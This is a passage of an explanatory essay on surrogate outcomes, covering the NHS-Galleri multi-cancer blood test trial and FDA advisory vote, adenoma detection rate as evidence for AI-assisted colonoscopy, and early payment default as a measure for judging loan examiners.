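The investigators acknowledge that the trial missed its main goal but put more emphasis on the reduction in stage IV diagnoses. Charles Swanton, one of the two chief investigators, told NHS-Galleri that this reduction is "clinically meaningful" because the outlook at stage IV is so much worse. CLP's *Galleri Multi-Cancer Blood Test Reduces Stage IV Diagnoses* (2026) reported that GRAIL stressed the same result, particularly in the third round, when it presented the trial at a cancer conference. GRAIL paid for the trial and was responsible for its design and analysis, working with a Cancer Research UK trials unit.

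Doctors diagnosed 21% fewer cancers after an emergency admission or visit in the tested group than in the control group (225 versus 286). Patients whose cancers are found in an emergency tend to die sooner than other patients, even those with the same type and stage of cancer.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial with an editorial on whether the test is ready for population-wide screening. The editorial's answer is "an unambiguous 'no'", according to *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). In *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle* (Mogensen, 2026), Ajay Goel, a cancer researcher at City of Hope in California, calls the test an important advance but says there is still no long-term evidence of fewer advanced cancers and fewer deaths.

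The main reason to hold the investigators to the measure they fixed in advance is to stop them from picking a stage after seeing the data. They had planned for this by deciding to run their significance tests in a set order and stop at the first failure. The combined measure came first and failed, so they present the stage IV results as descriptive. GRAIL also had good reason to reconsider its measure earlier, but stood by it after IARC's pooled analysis in 2024, The Cancer Letter reported.

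The stage IV result is still more credible here than in the ovarian trial, because the NHS-Galleri investigators named stage IV incidence in advance as a secondary outcome, while the ovarian investigators singled it out afterwards. There is also a plausible reason for the combined measure to miss a real benefit. But Swanton's description of a reduction of more than 20% that strengthened by the third year is too generous. The reduction over the whole trial was 14%, and the larger figures come from the second and third rounds. The strengthening is also not well established. A difference as large as the one between the first and third rounds would arise by chance about one time in four, and when the investigators included all routinely staged cancers, the reduction was 22% in the second round and 20% in the third.

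The finding is a good reason to keep following the participants, but it is too weak to justify offering the test to millions of people.

### Positive results that doctors could not confirm

*Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) compared the algorithm's results with the cancers that doctors diagnosed within 12 months. The algorithm gave 1,801 positive results over the three rounds, and doctors found a new cancer after 937 of them (52%). It missed 2,114 cancers, more than two thirds of those diagnosed.

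The other 864 positive results count as false alarms, but some may have been correct. In the first round, 303 people had a positive result but doctors found no new cancer within a year. Over the next two rounds, 54 of them were diagnosed with cancer. If they had been at the same risk as everyone else in the trial, the number would have been about 9. In 44 of the 54, the cancer was in an organ the algorithm had originally predicted.

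When a doctor investigates a positive result and sends the patient home without a cancer diagnosis, the effect is much like overriding the test. All 54 of these decisions looked right after one year, but many looked like missed opportunities after three. The one-year surrogate had counted errors as correct decisions. Neal and colleagues had no systematic records of the investigations, so they could not tell whether doctors had overlooked tumours visible on a scan or the tumours had still been too small for any scan to show.

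### The American advisers' vote

GRAIL has applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval to market Galleri for people aged 50 and over. US doctors can already order the test, although the FDA has not approved it. On 23 September 2026, the day after the trial's results appeared, a panel of ten outside experts considered the application. They voted ten to none that the test is safe, six to four that it is effective, and seven to two, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks.

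Some of that support was tentative. "Perhaps my yes is a hopeful rather than an accurate one," said panel member Victor van Berkel, according to ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026). The panel also objected to the phrase "early detection", because GRAIL had not shown that the test is effective at detecting cancer early. The English data give that objection some support, since only 39% of the cancers the test found were at stage I or II, compared with 67% of those it missed. Part of the gap arises because the test misses most prostate and breast cancers, which doctors often find early by other means.

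Another worry was that people with a negative result might skip their usual screening or ignore symptoms. NHS-Galleri cannot show whether this happens, because the nurses never told participants about negative results. In routine use, patients would know they had tested negative, and any harm from false reassurance would be additional to the effects the trial measured.

The FDA said it will not consider clinical benefit when deciding on approval, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026). So the trial's failure to meet its main outcome need not prevent approval, but it may matter more to insurers. A law passed in January 2026 allows Medicare to cover approved tests of this kind from 2029, but only if they provide clinical benefit, the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reports.

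The FDA usually follows its advisers but doesn't have to. *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers' backing* (Kelly, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Canaccord Genuity called the vote a solid predictor of approval. No decision was public by early December 2026. MedTech Dive reported that GRAIL's chief executive had told analysts before the meeting that the company expected approval in the first part of 2027.

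### When the deaths will be known

Sasieni and colleagues plan to analyse cancer deaths three and six years after the final visits. The last participants gave their third blood sample around July 2024, so the two analyses should cover deaths up to about July 2027 and July 2030 and be published some time after each date.

Even those results may be inconclusive, because the trial is too small to detect a difference in deaths reliably. Testing the control group's stored first blood samples could help, because researchers could then compare deaths among people who would have tested positive with deaths among people in the tested group who did test positive. About 99% of participants in the first round tested negative and were not told, so leaving them out would remove many deaths that the first round of testing could not have affected.

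## Polyps found: a measure of doctors applied to AI-assisted colonoscopy

Colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as detect it. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel, looks for polyps (small growths on the lining) and removes them. Most bowel cancers develop from one kind of polyp, the adenoma, so people whose doctor misses fewer adenomas should be less likely to get cancer later. The adenoma detection rate is the share of a doctor's screening colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. A doctor who screens 200 people and finds adenomas in 60 of them has a rate of 30%, whether those 60 people had one adenoma each or five.

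Pathologists can confirm an adenoma soon after a colonoscopy, while a cancer that grows from a missed one may take years to appear. Researchers therefore adopted the adenoma detection rate as a surrogate for judging doctors. Software that marks polyps on the screen during the examination raises this rate. The case for using the software depends on whether the rate, which researchers validated on unaided doctors, still predicts later cancers when the additional detections come from software.

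### Doctors who find more adenomas

Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, compared 136 doctors at the American health system Kaiser Permanente, using 314,872 colonoscopies from 1998 to 2010. They counted interval cancers, which they defined as bowel cancers diagnosed between six months and ten years after a colonoscopy. They found 712, of which 147 were fatal.

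| Doctor's detection rate | Interval cancers per 10,000 person-years | Risk relative to the lowest group, adjusted for differences between patients |
|---|---|---|
| 7–19% | 9.8 | 1 |
| 19–24% | 8.6 | 0.93 |
| 24–28% | 8.0 | 0.85 |
| 28–34% | 7.0 | 0.70 |
| 34–53% | 4.8 | 0.52 |

Each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with 3% fewer interval cancers and 5% fewer fatal ones. If the relationship is causal, moving a doctor from the lowest detection group to the highest would prevent one cancer over ten years for every 213 colonoscopies.

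A 2010 Polish study of 186 doctors and 45,026 patients had found a similar link. People whose doctor had a detection rate below 20% were 10 to 12 times as likely to develop an interval cancer as people whose doctor had a higher rate, according to *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*. But the study included only 42 such cancers, as Corley and colleagues point out, so the true difference could be much smaller.

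This evidence is an association between doctors, so it is neither individual-level nor trial-level. For an individual patient, an adenoma is a sign of higher cancer risk. In the Kaiser data, people having surveillance colonoscopies, many of whom had had polyps before, developed interval cancers at a rate of 8.9 per 10,000 person-years, compared with 5.0 for people being screened. No one randomly assigned doctors to have high or low detection rates, and those who find more adenomas may also do other things better. Corley and colleagues suggest that doctors with low rates may remove polyps less completely, leaving tissue that can turn into cancer. The researchers also couldn't adjust for how well patients had emptied their bowels beforehand.

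Better evidence comes from doctors whose rates changed. *Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer* (Kaminski et al., 2017) covered 146,860 colonoscopies by 294 doctors in the Polish screening programme, which sent them yearly feedback on their performance. About three quarters of the doctors moved up at least one category of detection or stayed in the top one. Their patients had 37% fewer interval cancers (95% confidence interval 12% to 55%) and half as many deaths from them. This is closer to the effect of an intervention, but a doctor who responds to feedback by looking harder may become more careful in other ways too.

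Two later studies disagree about whether the benefit continues at high detection rates. *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk* (Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues, 2025) followed patients of 789 Polish doctors for a median of ten years. Among doctors who started below 26%, patients of those who improved had 31.8 cancers per 100,000 person-years, compared with 40.7 for patients of those who didn't, according to Healio's *Improved physician ADR from a baseline of less than 26% linked to lower CRC risk* (2025). Among doctors who started at 26% or above, the figure was about 23 whether or not they improved. A 2022 American study of 735,396 patients of 383 doctors, summarised in the American College of Gastroenterology's *Time to Increase Adenoma Detection Rate Benchmarks for Screening Colonoscopies*, found the same 3% reduction per point as Corley and colleagues.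 The Hospitalist reported that this held even at high rates.

The Polish result is uncertain, because its confidence interval includes a fall of about a quarter among patients of doctors whose rates started high and improved. But the Polish study measured what happens when a doctor's rate goes up, which is the relevant question for software, while the American study compared doctors with one another.

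### What the software finds

The software puts a box or other mark on the video wherever it detects a possible polyp, and the doctor decides whether there is one and whether to remove it. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives pooled results from 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients.

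| Share of patients in whom doctors found at least one | Without AI | With AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% | 1.21 (1.15–1.28) |
| Advanced adenoma or similar advanced lesion | 11.5% | 12.7% | 1.16 (1.02–1.32) |
| Non-neoplastic polyp | 28.8% | 34.0% | 1.11 (1.04–1.19) |

Advanced adenomas are large or have cells that are more abnormal, and they are the most likely to become cancer. Non-neoplastic polyps are harmless growths that doctors often remove anyway. For every 100 people examined, the software led doctors to find an adenoma in eight more people, an advanced adenoma in about one more, and a harmless polyp in five more.

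The number of adenomas gives a less favourable picture than the number of patients. With AI, doctors found 0.87 adenomas per colonoscopy instead of 0.65, but only 0.13 advanced adenomas instead of 0.12. So about 18% of the adenomas that doctors found unaided were advanced, compared with roughly 5% of the additional ones. (The two counts come from overlapping but different sets of trials, and the second could be anywhere from zero to 9%.)

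Newer analyses have not settled whether the software helps doctors find dangerous lesions. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, published in March 2026, pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients. Adenoma detection rose by 15% to 26% with the three systems that had the firmest evidence. Two of these also helped doctors find more sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, easily missed polyps that can become cancer. But *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy* (2026) cites another analysis of 48 trials that found no significant gain in detection of advanced adenomas or serrated lesions with any system.

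Doctors who already find many adenomas seem to gain less. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised 1,356 people in Taiwan. Detection was no worse with the software than without it, but rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup who had tested positive for blood in their stool. That rise came from tiny adenomas and meant that patients needed more frequent follow-up.

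Results from routine practice are also mixed. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports a gain at one hospital but cites several other studies that found none. Doctors in trials know when the software is on, so some may look more carefully. Bretthauer and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on detection as low, partly because investigators may not have published disappointing trials.

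As in mammography, nobody checks the findings that the doctor dismisses, so the detection rate leaves out adenomas that the software marked and the doctor wrongly ignored. Investigators can find some of these by examining the same patient twice in succession and counting what the first examination missed. In six trials that measured missed adenomas, with 2,018 patients, doctors missed 35% without AI and 16% with it. This is good evidence that the software prevents oversights, though a missed adenoma counts the same whether it was 2 millimetres across or 20.

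### Why the relationship may change with AI

Suppose two doctors both have a detection rate of 45%, but one works unaided and the other would have a rate of 37% without software. To use the detection rate as a surrogate for cancer, we must assume that the two doctors' patients are equally safe. This is Prentice's criterion applied to doctors, and there are reasons to doubt that it holds.

A high unaided rate reflects thorough inspection as well as an eye for subtle polyps. A thorough doctor washes the bowel clean, looks behind its folds and takes time. The software analyses only what the camera shows, so it can't mark a polyp hidden behind a fold that the doctor didn't check. It also doesn't remove polyps, so if part of the protection that Corley and colleagues observed came from complete removal, the software would not provide that part.

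The additional adenomas that the software finds also seem to be mostly small, while a doctor who starts to inspect more thoroughly may find large, flat ones as well. Few of the small adenomas would become cancer in the patient's lifetime, and those that would may take longer than the ten years that most studies cover. Removing the ones that would not become cancer is a form of overdiagnosis.

The old relationship might still hold in part. The software may help most with adenomas that a doctor has on screen but fails to notice, and some of those will be dangerous. It may also make some doctors more thorough, since average inspection time in the trials was about half a minute longer when doctors used AI. The trials cannot show how much of the relationship holds, because none of them measured cancers or deaths.

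### Three guidelines from one model

Because it had no cancer data, a guideline panel convened by the *BMJ* commissioned a simulation of 100,000 people aged 60 to 69. Bretthauer and colleagues report the simulation's predictions.

| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
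| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

On these figures, about 58 more people need at least one follow-up colonoscopy for each cancer prevented, and more than 300 for each death prevented. The increase in follow-up colonoscopies is much more certain than the reduction in cancers and deaths.

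Three panels used these predictions in 2025 and reached three different positions. The *BMJ* panel suggested that doctors should not routinely use the software, as The Hospitalist (2025) reported. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against it in its *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025). The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation to use it in screening and surveillance. The majority thought most well-informed patients would accept additional colonoscopies for a small chance of avoiding cancer, while the minority thought the benefit was too small to justify them.

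All three panels were cautious, but the predicted benefit deserves even less weight than their positions suggest. According to Bretthauer and colleagues, the simulation's link between detection and cancer came from the study by Pilonis and colleagues, which compared doctors. The simulation is therefore based on the assumption that an adenoma found with software protects a patient as much as one found by a better doctor. The predicted 11 fewer cancers follow from that assumption, so they can't be evidence for it.

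The prediction also changes a great deal with the choice of study. If each point of detection prevents 3% of interval cancers, as in the American data, a gain of eight points would prevent about 22% of them. The simulation is more optimistic and has them falling from 34 to 23 per 10,000, or by 32%. But if improvement above 26% brings no further benefit, as the Polish data suggest, doctors who already detect adenomas in 37% of patients would prevent no additional cancers by using AI. (The trials included some higher-risk patients, so 37% in a trial may correspond to a lower rate in ordinary screening.)

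A 2022 simulation covered a longer period and gave a more favourable result on cost. It modelled Americans from age 50 to 100, with a colonoscopy every ten years until 80. Compared with no screening, colonoscopy reduced bowel cancers by 44.2% without AI and 48.9% with it, and AI saved $57 per person, according to CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*. The longer period is an advantage because small adenomas grow slowly, but every such model relies on an assumption about how much cancer an additional detection prevents.

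In *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, the AGA calls the higher detection rate "an important surrogate outcome" but wants evidence on cancers and deaths before it takes a position. It also asks for studies of the polyps that matter most, including advanced adenomas and those that are hard to see.

### Cancers after AI-assisted colonoscopy

Investigators presented what looked like such evidence at a conference in May 2026. They used American health records to compare colonoscopies from 2015 to 2019 with colonoscopies from 2022 to 2025, matching more than 1.5 million patients in each group. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (2026) reports that 0.21% of patients in the earlier group and 0.11% in the later one were diagnosed with bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after the examination,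 a fall of 47%.

The result is very weak evidence about AI. The investigators compared two periods rather than colonoscopies with and without the software, so anything else that changed between the periods could explain the difference. The records also omit most of the adenomas doctors find. The recorded detection rates, 1.8% and 3.6%, are around a tenth of the actual rates, so the apparent doubling may reflect a change in how hospitals record polyps.

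Follow-up could be a bigger problem, because someone who had a colonoscopy in late 2025 cannot have had 36 months of follow-up by May 2026. If the later colonoscopies were spread evenly over the four years and the records ran to the end of 2025, those patients had on average only 56% of the follow-up the earlier group had. Unless the investigators corrected for this, the shorter follow-up alone would reduce the number of recorded cancers by about 44%, nearly the whole effect.

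A randomised trial called ACCEPT should eventually give a better answer. Its investigators plan to include about 220,000 people in Europe and Japan and had enrolled 10,000 by April 2024, according to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*. They will compare bowel cancers and deaths after ten years, according to the OmicsDI record *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*, so follow-up of even the first 10,000 participants will not finish until 2034.

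The trial is large enough to test the simulation's prediction for cancers. With 110,000 people in each group, 11 fewer cancers per 10,000 would mean about 780 cancers instead of 900, and the trial would have roughly a five-in-six chance of detecting the difference. For deaths, the expected numbers are 143 and 165, and the chance of detecting the difference is only about one in four. An effect on deaths has been hard to show even for colonoscopy itself. AGA's *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years* reports that in a trial of 84,583 people, an invitation to a single colonoscopy reduced bowel cancers by 19% over 13 years but did not significantly reduce deaths.

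In ACCEPT, the same doctors use the software on some days and work without it on others. At four Polish centres in the trial, the team compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. OperA, the research project that includes ACCEPT, announced in August 2025 that continuous exposure to AI might reduce doctors' skills. If it does, patients in the control group are getting worse examinations than they would from doctors who had never used the software, and the benefit of introducing it will look larger in the trial than it is.

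Some evidence may come sooner from Hong Kong, where researchers are inviting back participants in a randomised trial of 856 people to see whether those examined with AI have fewer new growths three years later (The Chinese University of Hong Kong, *Longterm effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted colonoscopy on adenoma recurrence*). New growths are still a surrogate, but unlike the detection rate, they would show whether the first examination left the bowel clearer.

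### Stopping after the first adenoma

Health systems also use the detection rate to judge individual doctors, which gives doctors a reason to raise it in ways that don't help patients. Only the first adenoma found in a patient counts towards the rate. In a 2013 commentary, NEJM Clinician warned that this may encourage a "one and done" approach, in which doctors search less carefully after finding one adenoma. Payment may add to the problem, because some insurers pay the same fee for removing one polyp as for several.

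Two hypothetical doctors each examine 100 people. In both groups, 20 people have one adenoma and 20 have three, so each group has 80 adenomas. The first doctor finds them all. The second stops after the first adenoma in each patient and leaves 40 behind. Both have a detection rate of 40%.

The proposed remedy is to count adenomas per colonoscopy, which gives 0.8 for the first doctor and 0.4 for the second. This measure would also identify doctors who rarely find a second adenoma, but not the reason. They may stop looking after the first, be less skilled, or have patients with fewer polyps. Researchers have suspected for years that doctors stop early, but there is little direct evidence that the rating causes them to.

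The count matters for AI too, because the detection rate misses many of the extra adenomas doctors find with the software. In the pooled trials, doctors using it found 22 more adenomas per 100 colonoscopies but found adenomas in only 8 more patients. If those 8 patients had one adenoma each, the other 14 adenomas were in patients who already counted towards the rate. The software keeps marking polyps after the first, so it may partly counteract any tendency for doctors to stop looking once they have found one.

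Switching to adenomas per colonoscopy would make the software look better without providing better evidence about cancer. AI raised the number of adenomas per colonoscopy by about 34%, the detection rate by 22% and the number of advanced adenomas by only about 8%. A doctor rewarded for the total would gain as much from finding three tiny adenomas as from finding three large ones. ACCEPT counts patients with advanced adenomas as a separate early outcome, which is a better guide to danger but requires more patients because such adenomas are less common. None of these counts measures how completely doctors remove the polyps they find. *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* (Rex, 2023) describes this skill as only now emerging as a possible measure of quality.

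## Early payment default, and loan examiners judged on short-term results

It is hard to know whether doctors stop looking after the first polyp because health systems rate them on finding one. The effect of rewarding reviewers for a surrogate is easier to see in lending, because lenders record every payment and can compare a loan's early result with its final one. Their usual surrogate is early payment default, and economists have studied a British lender that based its staff's bonuses partly on a version of it.

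### What early payment default measures

Early payment default means serious delinquency within the first few payments of a loan, but there is no standard window. Open Risk Manual's *Early Payment Default* defines it only as default shortly after the loan begins, while *Juvenile Delinquent Mortgages* (Haughwout, Peach and Tracy, 2008) counts mortgages at least 90 days overdue within a year. First payment default is the narrowest version, in which the borrower misses the first payment (Nguyen, 2024, *What Lenders Need to Know About First Payment Default*).

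A borrower who stops paying almost immediately has had little time to lose a job or fall ill, so the cause probably existed when the lender approved the loan. The borrower may never have meant to repay, may have overstated their income, or may have agreed to payments they could not afford. A careful reviewer could have caught any of these problems, so early payment default is an attractive measure for judging approvals. American mortgage lenders often guaranteed a loan's performance for its first year for the same reason, according to Haughwout and colleagues.

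The short window leaves out whatever goes wrong later, such as redundancy, illness, divorce, a jump in payments when a low introductory rate ends, or a fall in the value of the house. Haughwout and colleagues note that a serious financial shock is less likely in the first year of a mortgage than over its whole life. *Semi-structured multi-state delinquency model for mortgage default* (2026) followed about 150,000 American mortgages whose first payments fell due between March 2016 and February 2019. The share that were up to date declined gradually over the first 50 months, and the decline sped up during the pandemic, when the loans were between one and four years old. A first-year measure would have missed this faster decline, which no reviewer could have foreseen.

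The risk of default varies over a loan's life. In the residential mortgage data used by *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (2025), it started high, fell, then rose again. The tutorial attributes the early peak to new owners struggling with their payments and the later one to older loans that failed soon after the 2008 financial crisis. Early defaults also cost more, because the borrower has repaid so little. *FSL-BDP* (2026), which models when borrowers default, distinguishes a group predicted to default at 5.4 months on average from another at 20.3 months, and points out that a yes-or-no record of default treats the two alike. Early payment default may therefore be a better guide to how much money a lender will lose than to how many borrowers will default.

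Even within the first year, some defaults have little to do with whether the approval was sound. Many subprime borrowers pay their property tax in one large sum, and the due date depends on where they live. Anderson and Dokko (2011), in *Liquidity Problems and Early Payment Default Among Subprime Mortgages*, used these differences as a natural experiment and found that borrowers whose first tax bill came nine months later were about 4% less likely to default in the first year.

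Changes in record-keeping can also move delinquency figures. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures American mortgages, reports an early payment default rate in the *Quarterly Report to Congress* from HUD, the US housing department. A related figure, the share of FHA loans at least 90 days overdue, rose from 3.57% in September 2025 to 5.23% in January 2026. The Center for Responsible Lending attributes 92% of that rise to a new rule. Borrowers who get help with their arrears must now make three payments in a row before the FHA counts their loan as up to date, so these loans stay in the overdue figures for longer.

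### The subprime mortgages of 2005 to 2007

The best-known use of early default as a warning came before the 2008 financial crisis. Haughwout and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, analysed about 115,000 American mortgages that lenders made between 2001 and April 2007 and sold to investors. All were either subprime, typically made to people with poor credit records or heavy debts, or "Alt-A", typically made to more creditworthy people who did not document their income or assets. Early defaults rose from 2.7% of the loans made in 2003 to 10% of those made in 2007.

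The surrogate worked as an early warning, because an investor could see within a year that the newer loans were much worse. Loans made in 2005 had as many serious delinquencies after 12 months as the 2003 loans had after 20 months, and loans made in 2006 had more after 12 months than the 2003 loans had after 30.

It was much harder to tell whether the people approving the loans were to blame. Haughwout and colleagues estimated how much of the increase in early defaults since 2003 came from looser lending standards and how much from the economy, chiefly house prices. For subprime loans made in 2006, the economy added 2.4 percentage points to the early default rate and looser standards added 0.9. For 2007, the economy added 4.1 points and looser standards added less than one. A lender that judged the people approving its loans by early defaults would have blamed them for an increase caused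 mainly by the housing slump.

Rising house prices had also made the earlier loans look better than they were. When prices are rising quickly, a borrower who can't keep up the payments can sell the house or take out a new mortgage, and the lender records the old loan as repaid. Prices rose by nearly 14% in 2003, so many people who had borrowed the full value of their homes had some equity within a year. Some loans that were unaffordable from the start will therefore have had clean early records.

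The split between lending standards and the economy is less certain than these figures suggest, because the model accounted for at most 43% of the rise in subprime early defaults in any year. Some of the rest could be due to bad underwriting that didn't show in the loan files. Subprime loans with limited proof of income had an early default rate about 3 percentage points higher than fully documented loans with the same stated risks, which suggests that some borrowers misstated those risks. Haughwout and colleagues also cite a small sample of defaulted subprime loans in which 66% of borrowers had misrepresented whether they would live in the house. Other researchers gave lending standards a larger role. Demyanyk and van Hemert, using similar data, considered them the main cause, and *An Empirical Model of Subprime Mortgage Default from 2000 to 2007* names both falling house prices and worsening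 loan quality as main drivers.

Many subprime loans had a low introductory rate, but when the economist Paul Willen and others checked individual loan histories, they found no jump in payment trouble at the first rate change, as Willen (2009) told the US Senate's banking committee. Haughwout and colleagues likewise observed that defaults often came well before that change. The conventional explanation for the wave of foreclosures had been that borrowers defaulted when the introductory rate ended. A first-year measure would have missed such defaults entirely, so this blind spot mattered less than expected.

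### How many eventual defaulters miss an early payment

To use early payment default as a surrogate for individual loans, an evaluator needs to know what share of early defaulters go on to default for good, and what share of all eventual defaulters fell behind early. Suppose 100 of 1,000 loans eventually default. Thirty borrowers fall seriously behind in the first few months, and 20 of them are among the 100. Early delinquency is then a strong sign of eventual default, since two thirds of those borrowers default, but it identifies only a fifth of the eventual defaulters.

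There is little public evidence on the second figure. Lenders and credit bureaus could calculate it from their own records, but the closest published results measure something else.

The 2026 mortgage study comes closest to providing the first figure. It sorts loans that are behind on payments into two stages before default. Of the loans that reached the second stage, more than 60% went on to default, 17.4% caught up, and 7.0% went back to the first stage. But these loans could have fallen behind at any age, so the result does not show whether falling behind early is a worse sign than falling behind late.

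The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Student Loan Borrowers With Early Repayment Troubles Are 2.5 Times More Likely* (2021) compared Americans who were on track with repayment within three months to those who were not. The headline appears to overstate the result. The technical appendix (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2021) reports an analysis of 9,790 borrowers in which being on track had an odds ratio of 0.404 for ever defaulting, so the odds of default were about 2.5 times as high for the others. Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of its not happening, so they exaggerate differences when the event is common. If 20% of on-track borrowers defaulted, this odds ratio would imply a default rate of about 38% among the rest, not the 50% implied by "2.5 times more likely". The association among individual borrowers is substantial, but not strong enough to tell reliably which of them will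 default.

The final outcome of a personal loan takes three to five years to emerge. Croux, Jagtiani and colleagues (2020), in *Important Factors Determining Fintech Loan Default*, studied more than 1.3 million loans made through the American platform LendingClub and found an average default rate of about 20%. Five-year loans were more likely to default than three-year loans. The first three payments are only a twentieth of those due on a five-year loan, so a borrower who makes them still has years in which to default.

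Credit bureaus make stronger claims, but they also sell products for predicting early default. Equifax's *Spot Default Risk Early* quotes the company's head of risk analytics as saying that borrowers who miss an early payment are less likely to get back on track, but gives no figure. Experian's *Detect Early Payment Default Sooner* advertises "up to 205% lift" in detecting early delinquencies. This is a best case and, even if accurate, isn't evidence that early delinquency predicts final outcomes. Experian's *How leading lenders are detecting early payment default inside prime portfolios* makes a more plausible argument, that ordinary credit scores can't identify people who can repay but don't intend to, and that lenders misclassify much of this fraud as ordinary credit losses.

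### A lender that rewarded few early defaults

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) uses both early and later results for loans decided by reviewers with a known incentive, which most of this research lacks. The data came from a British company that made small, expensive loans to people with poor credit. The average first loan was about £290 for five and a half months, at an annual interest rate of 663%. Borrowers repaid weekly, and 35% of first loans ended in default.

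After a month in good standing, a borrower could "top up" the loan to its original amount, and the company's profits depended largely on top-ups over the following one to two years. The final outcome is therefore the company's long-run profit from a customer, meaning everything the customer paid minus everything the company lent, over the first loan and any later ones. A borrower could miss early payments and still be a profitable customer.

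First-time applicants who came to a branch and met a minimum credit score saw a loan examiner, who decided on the spot whether to lend. The examiner could not change the amount, the interest rate or the repayment schedule. The process resembles human review after an automated screen, although passing the screen was not a recommendation to lend.

The company paid examiners a salary plus a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The bonus did not depend on long-run profit. Staff turnover was 62% over six months, so most examiners would have left before anyone knew how profitable their customers were.

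A blind rotation system assigned each applicant to an examiner. People born in Britain could get any examiner on duty that day, while foreign-born applicants who did not speak English got one from the same ethnic background. Within each group, chance determined whether an applicant saw a lenient or a strict examiner. Dobbie and colleagues analysed 45,507 first applications to 254 examiners between May 2012 and December 2014. Applicants were 36 percentage points more likely to get a loan from the most lenient examiner than from the strictest.

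### Profits from borderline applicants

To find out whether examiners held some groups to a higher standard, one can compare the profit from each group's borderline applicants, whom a lenient examiner would approve and a strict one would refuse. If examiners apply the same standard to everyone, borderline applicants from every group should be equally profitable. If those from one group are more profitable, examiners must have been demanding more of that group. Comparing the average profit from all of each group's borrowers could mislead, because the averages include many easy approvals, and one group may have more of those than another.

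Random assignment makes this measurable. Suppose a lenient examiner and a strict one each see 100 similar applicants. The lenient examiner lends to 70 of them, who bring in £20,000 of profit, and the strict one lends to 60, who bring in £17,000. The ten extra borrowers account for the £3,000 difference, so a borderline applicant brings in an average profit of £300. Dobbie and colleagues applied this logic across all 254 examiners.

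| Borderline applicants | Long-run profit per borrower | Gap in profit (95% confidence interval) | Gap in default on the first loan (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants compared with people born in Britain | £767 and £197 | +£570 (£230 to £910) | −2.5 points (−25 to +20) |
| Older compared with younger | £688 and £340 | +£348 (£28 to £668) | −14.4 points (−35 to +6) |
| Women compared with men | £161 and £171 | −£10 (−£262 to +£241) | −8.3 points (−32 to +15) |

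Borderline immigrants were almost four times as profitable as borderline applicants born in Britain, and older borderline applicants were twice as profitable as younger ones. In this sense the examiners were biased against both groups, whatever their motives. A simple comparison of average borrowers would have suggested profit gaps of only £102 and £88. None of the differences between groups in early default was statistically significant, so an auditor who had only that measure would have found no clear evidence of bias.

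The long-run profit figures are incomplete for some customers, because profits build up over a year or two and the data end in February 2015, only a few months after some people applied. The figures also leave out the cost of running each loan. If immigrants and older borrowers more often paid late, and the company spent more on chasing them, the true gaps in profit would be smaller. Dobbie and colleagues consider their estimates far too large for such costs to explain, which is reasonable for immigrants, where the gap was about twice the size of the loan.

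### Did the bonus cause the bias?

Dobbie and colleagues argue that it did, and they use a simple model to show how. Suppose that an applicant's expected short-run result is β times their expected long-run profit, and that examiners approve anyone whose short-run result reaches some minimum:

β × expected profit ≥ minimum, or equivalently expected profit ≥ minimum / β

If the minimum is 100 and β is 0.5 for one group, its members get a loan when the company can expect a profit of at least £200 from them. If β is only 0.25 for another group, because its members have irregular incomes and often miss early payments despite being good customers in the long run, the threshold for them is £400. The examiner holds everyone to the same standard on the measure that determines the bonus, but refuses some people from the second group who are more profitable than some of those approved from the first.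 Competition needn't remove this bias, because other lenders also have to pay their staff before long-run profits are known.

If the bonus causes the bias, there should be no bias on the short-run measure. The estimates in the last column of the table are consistent with this but very imprecise. The estimated gap is close to zero for immigrants but large for older applicants. If borderline older applicants default 14 points less often than younger ones, examiners were holding them to a stricter standard even on the measure that affected the examiners' bonus, which would suggest prejudice or mistaken beliefs. The bonus therefore explains the bias against immigrants better than it explains the bias against older people.

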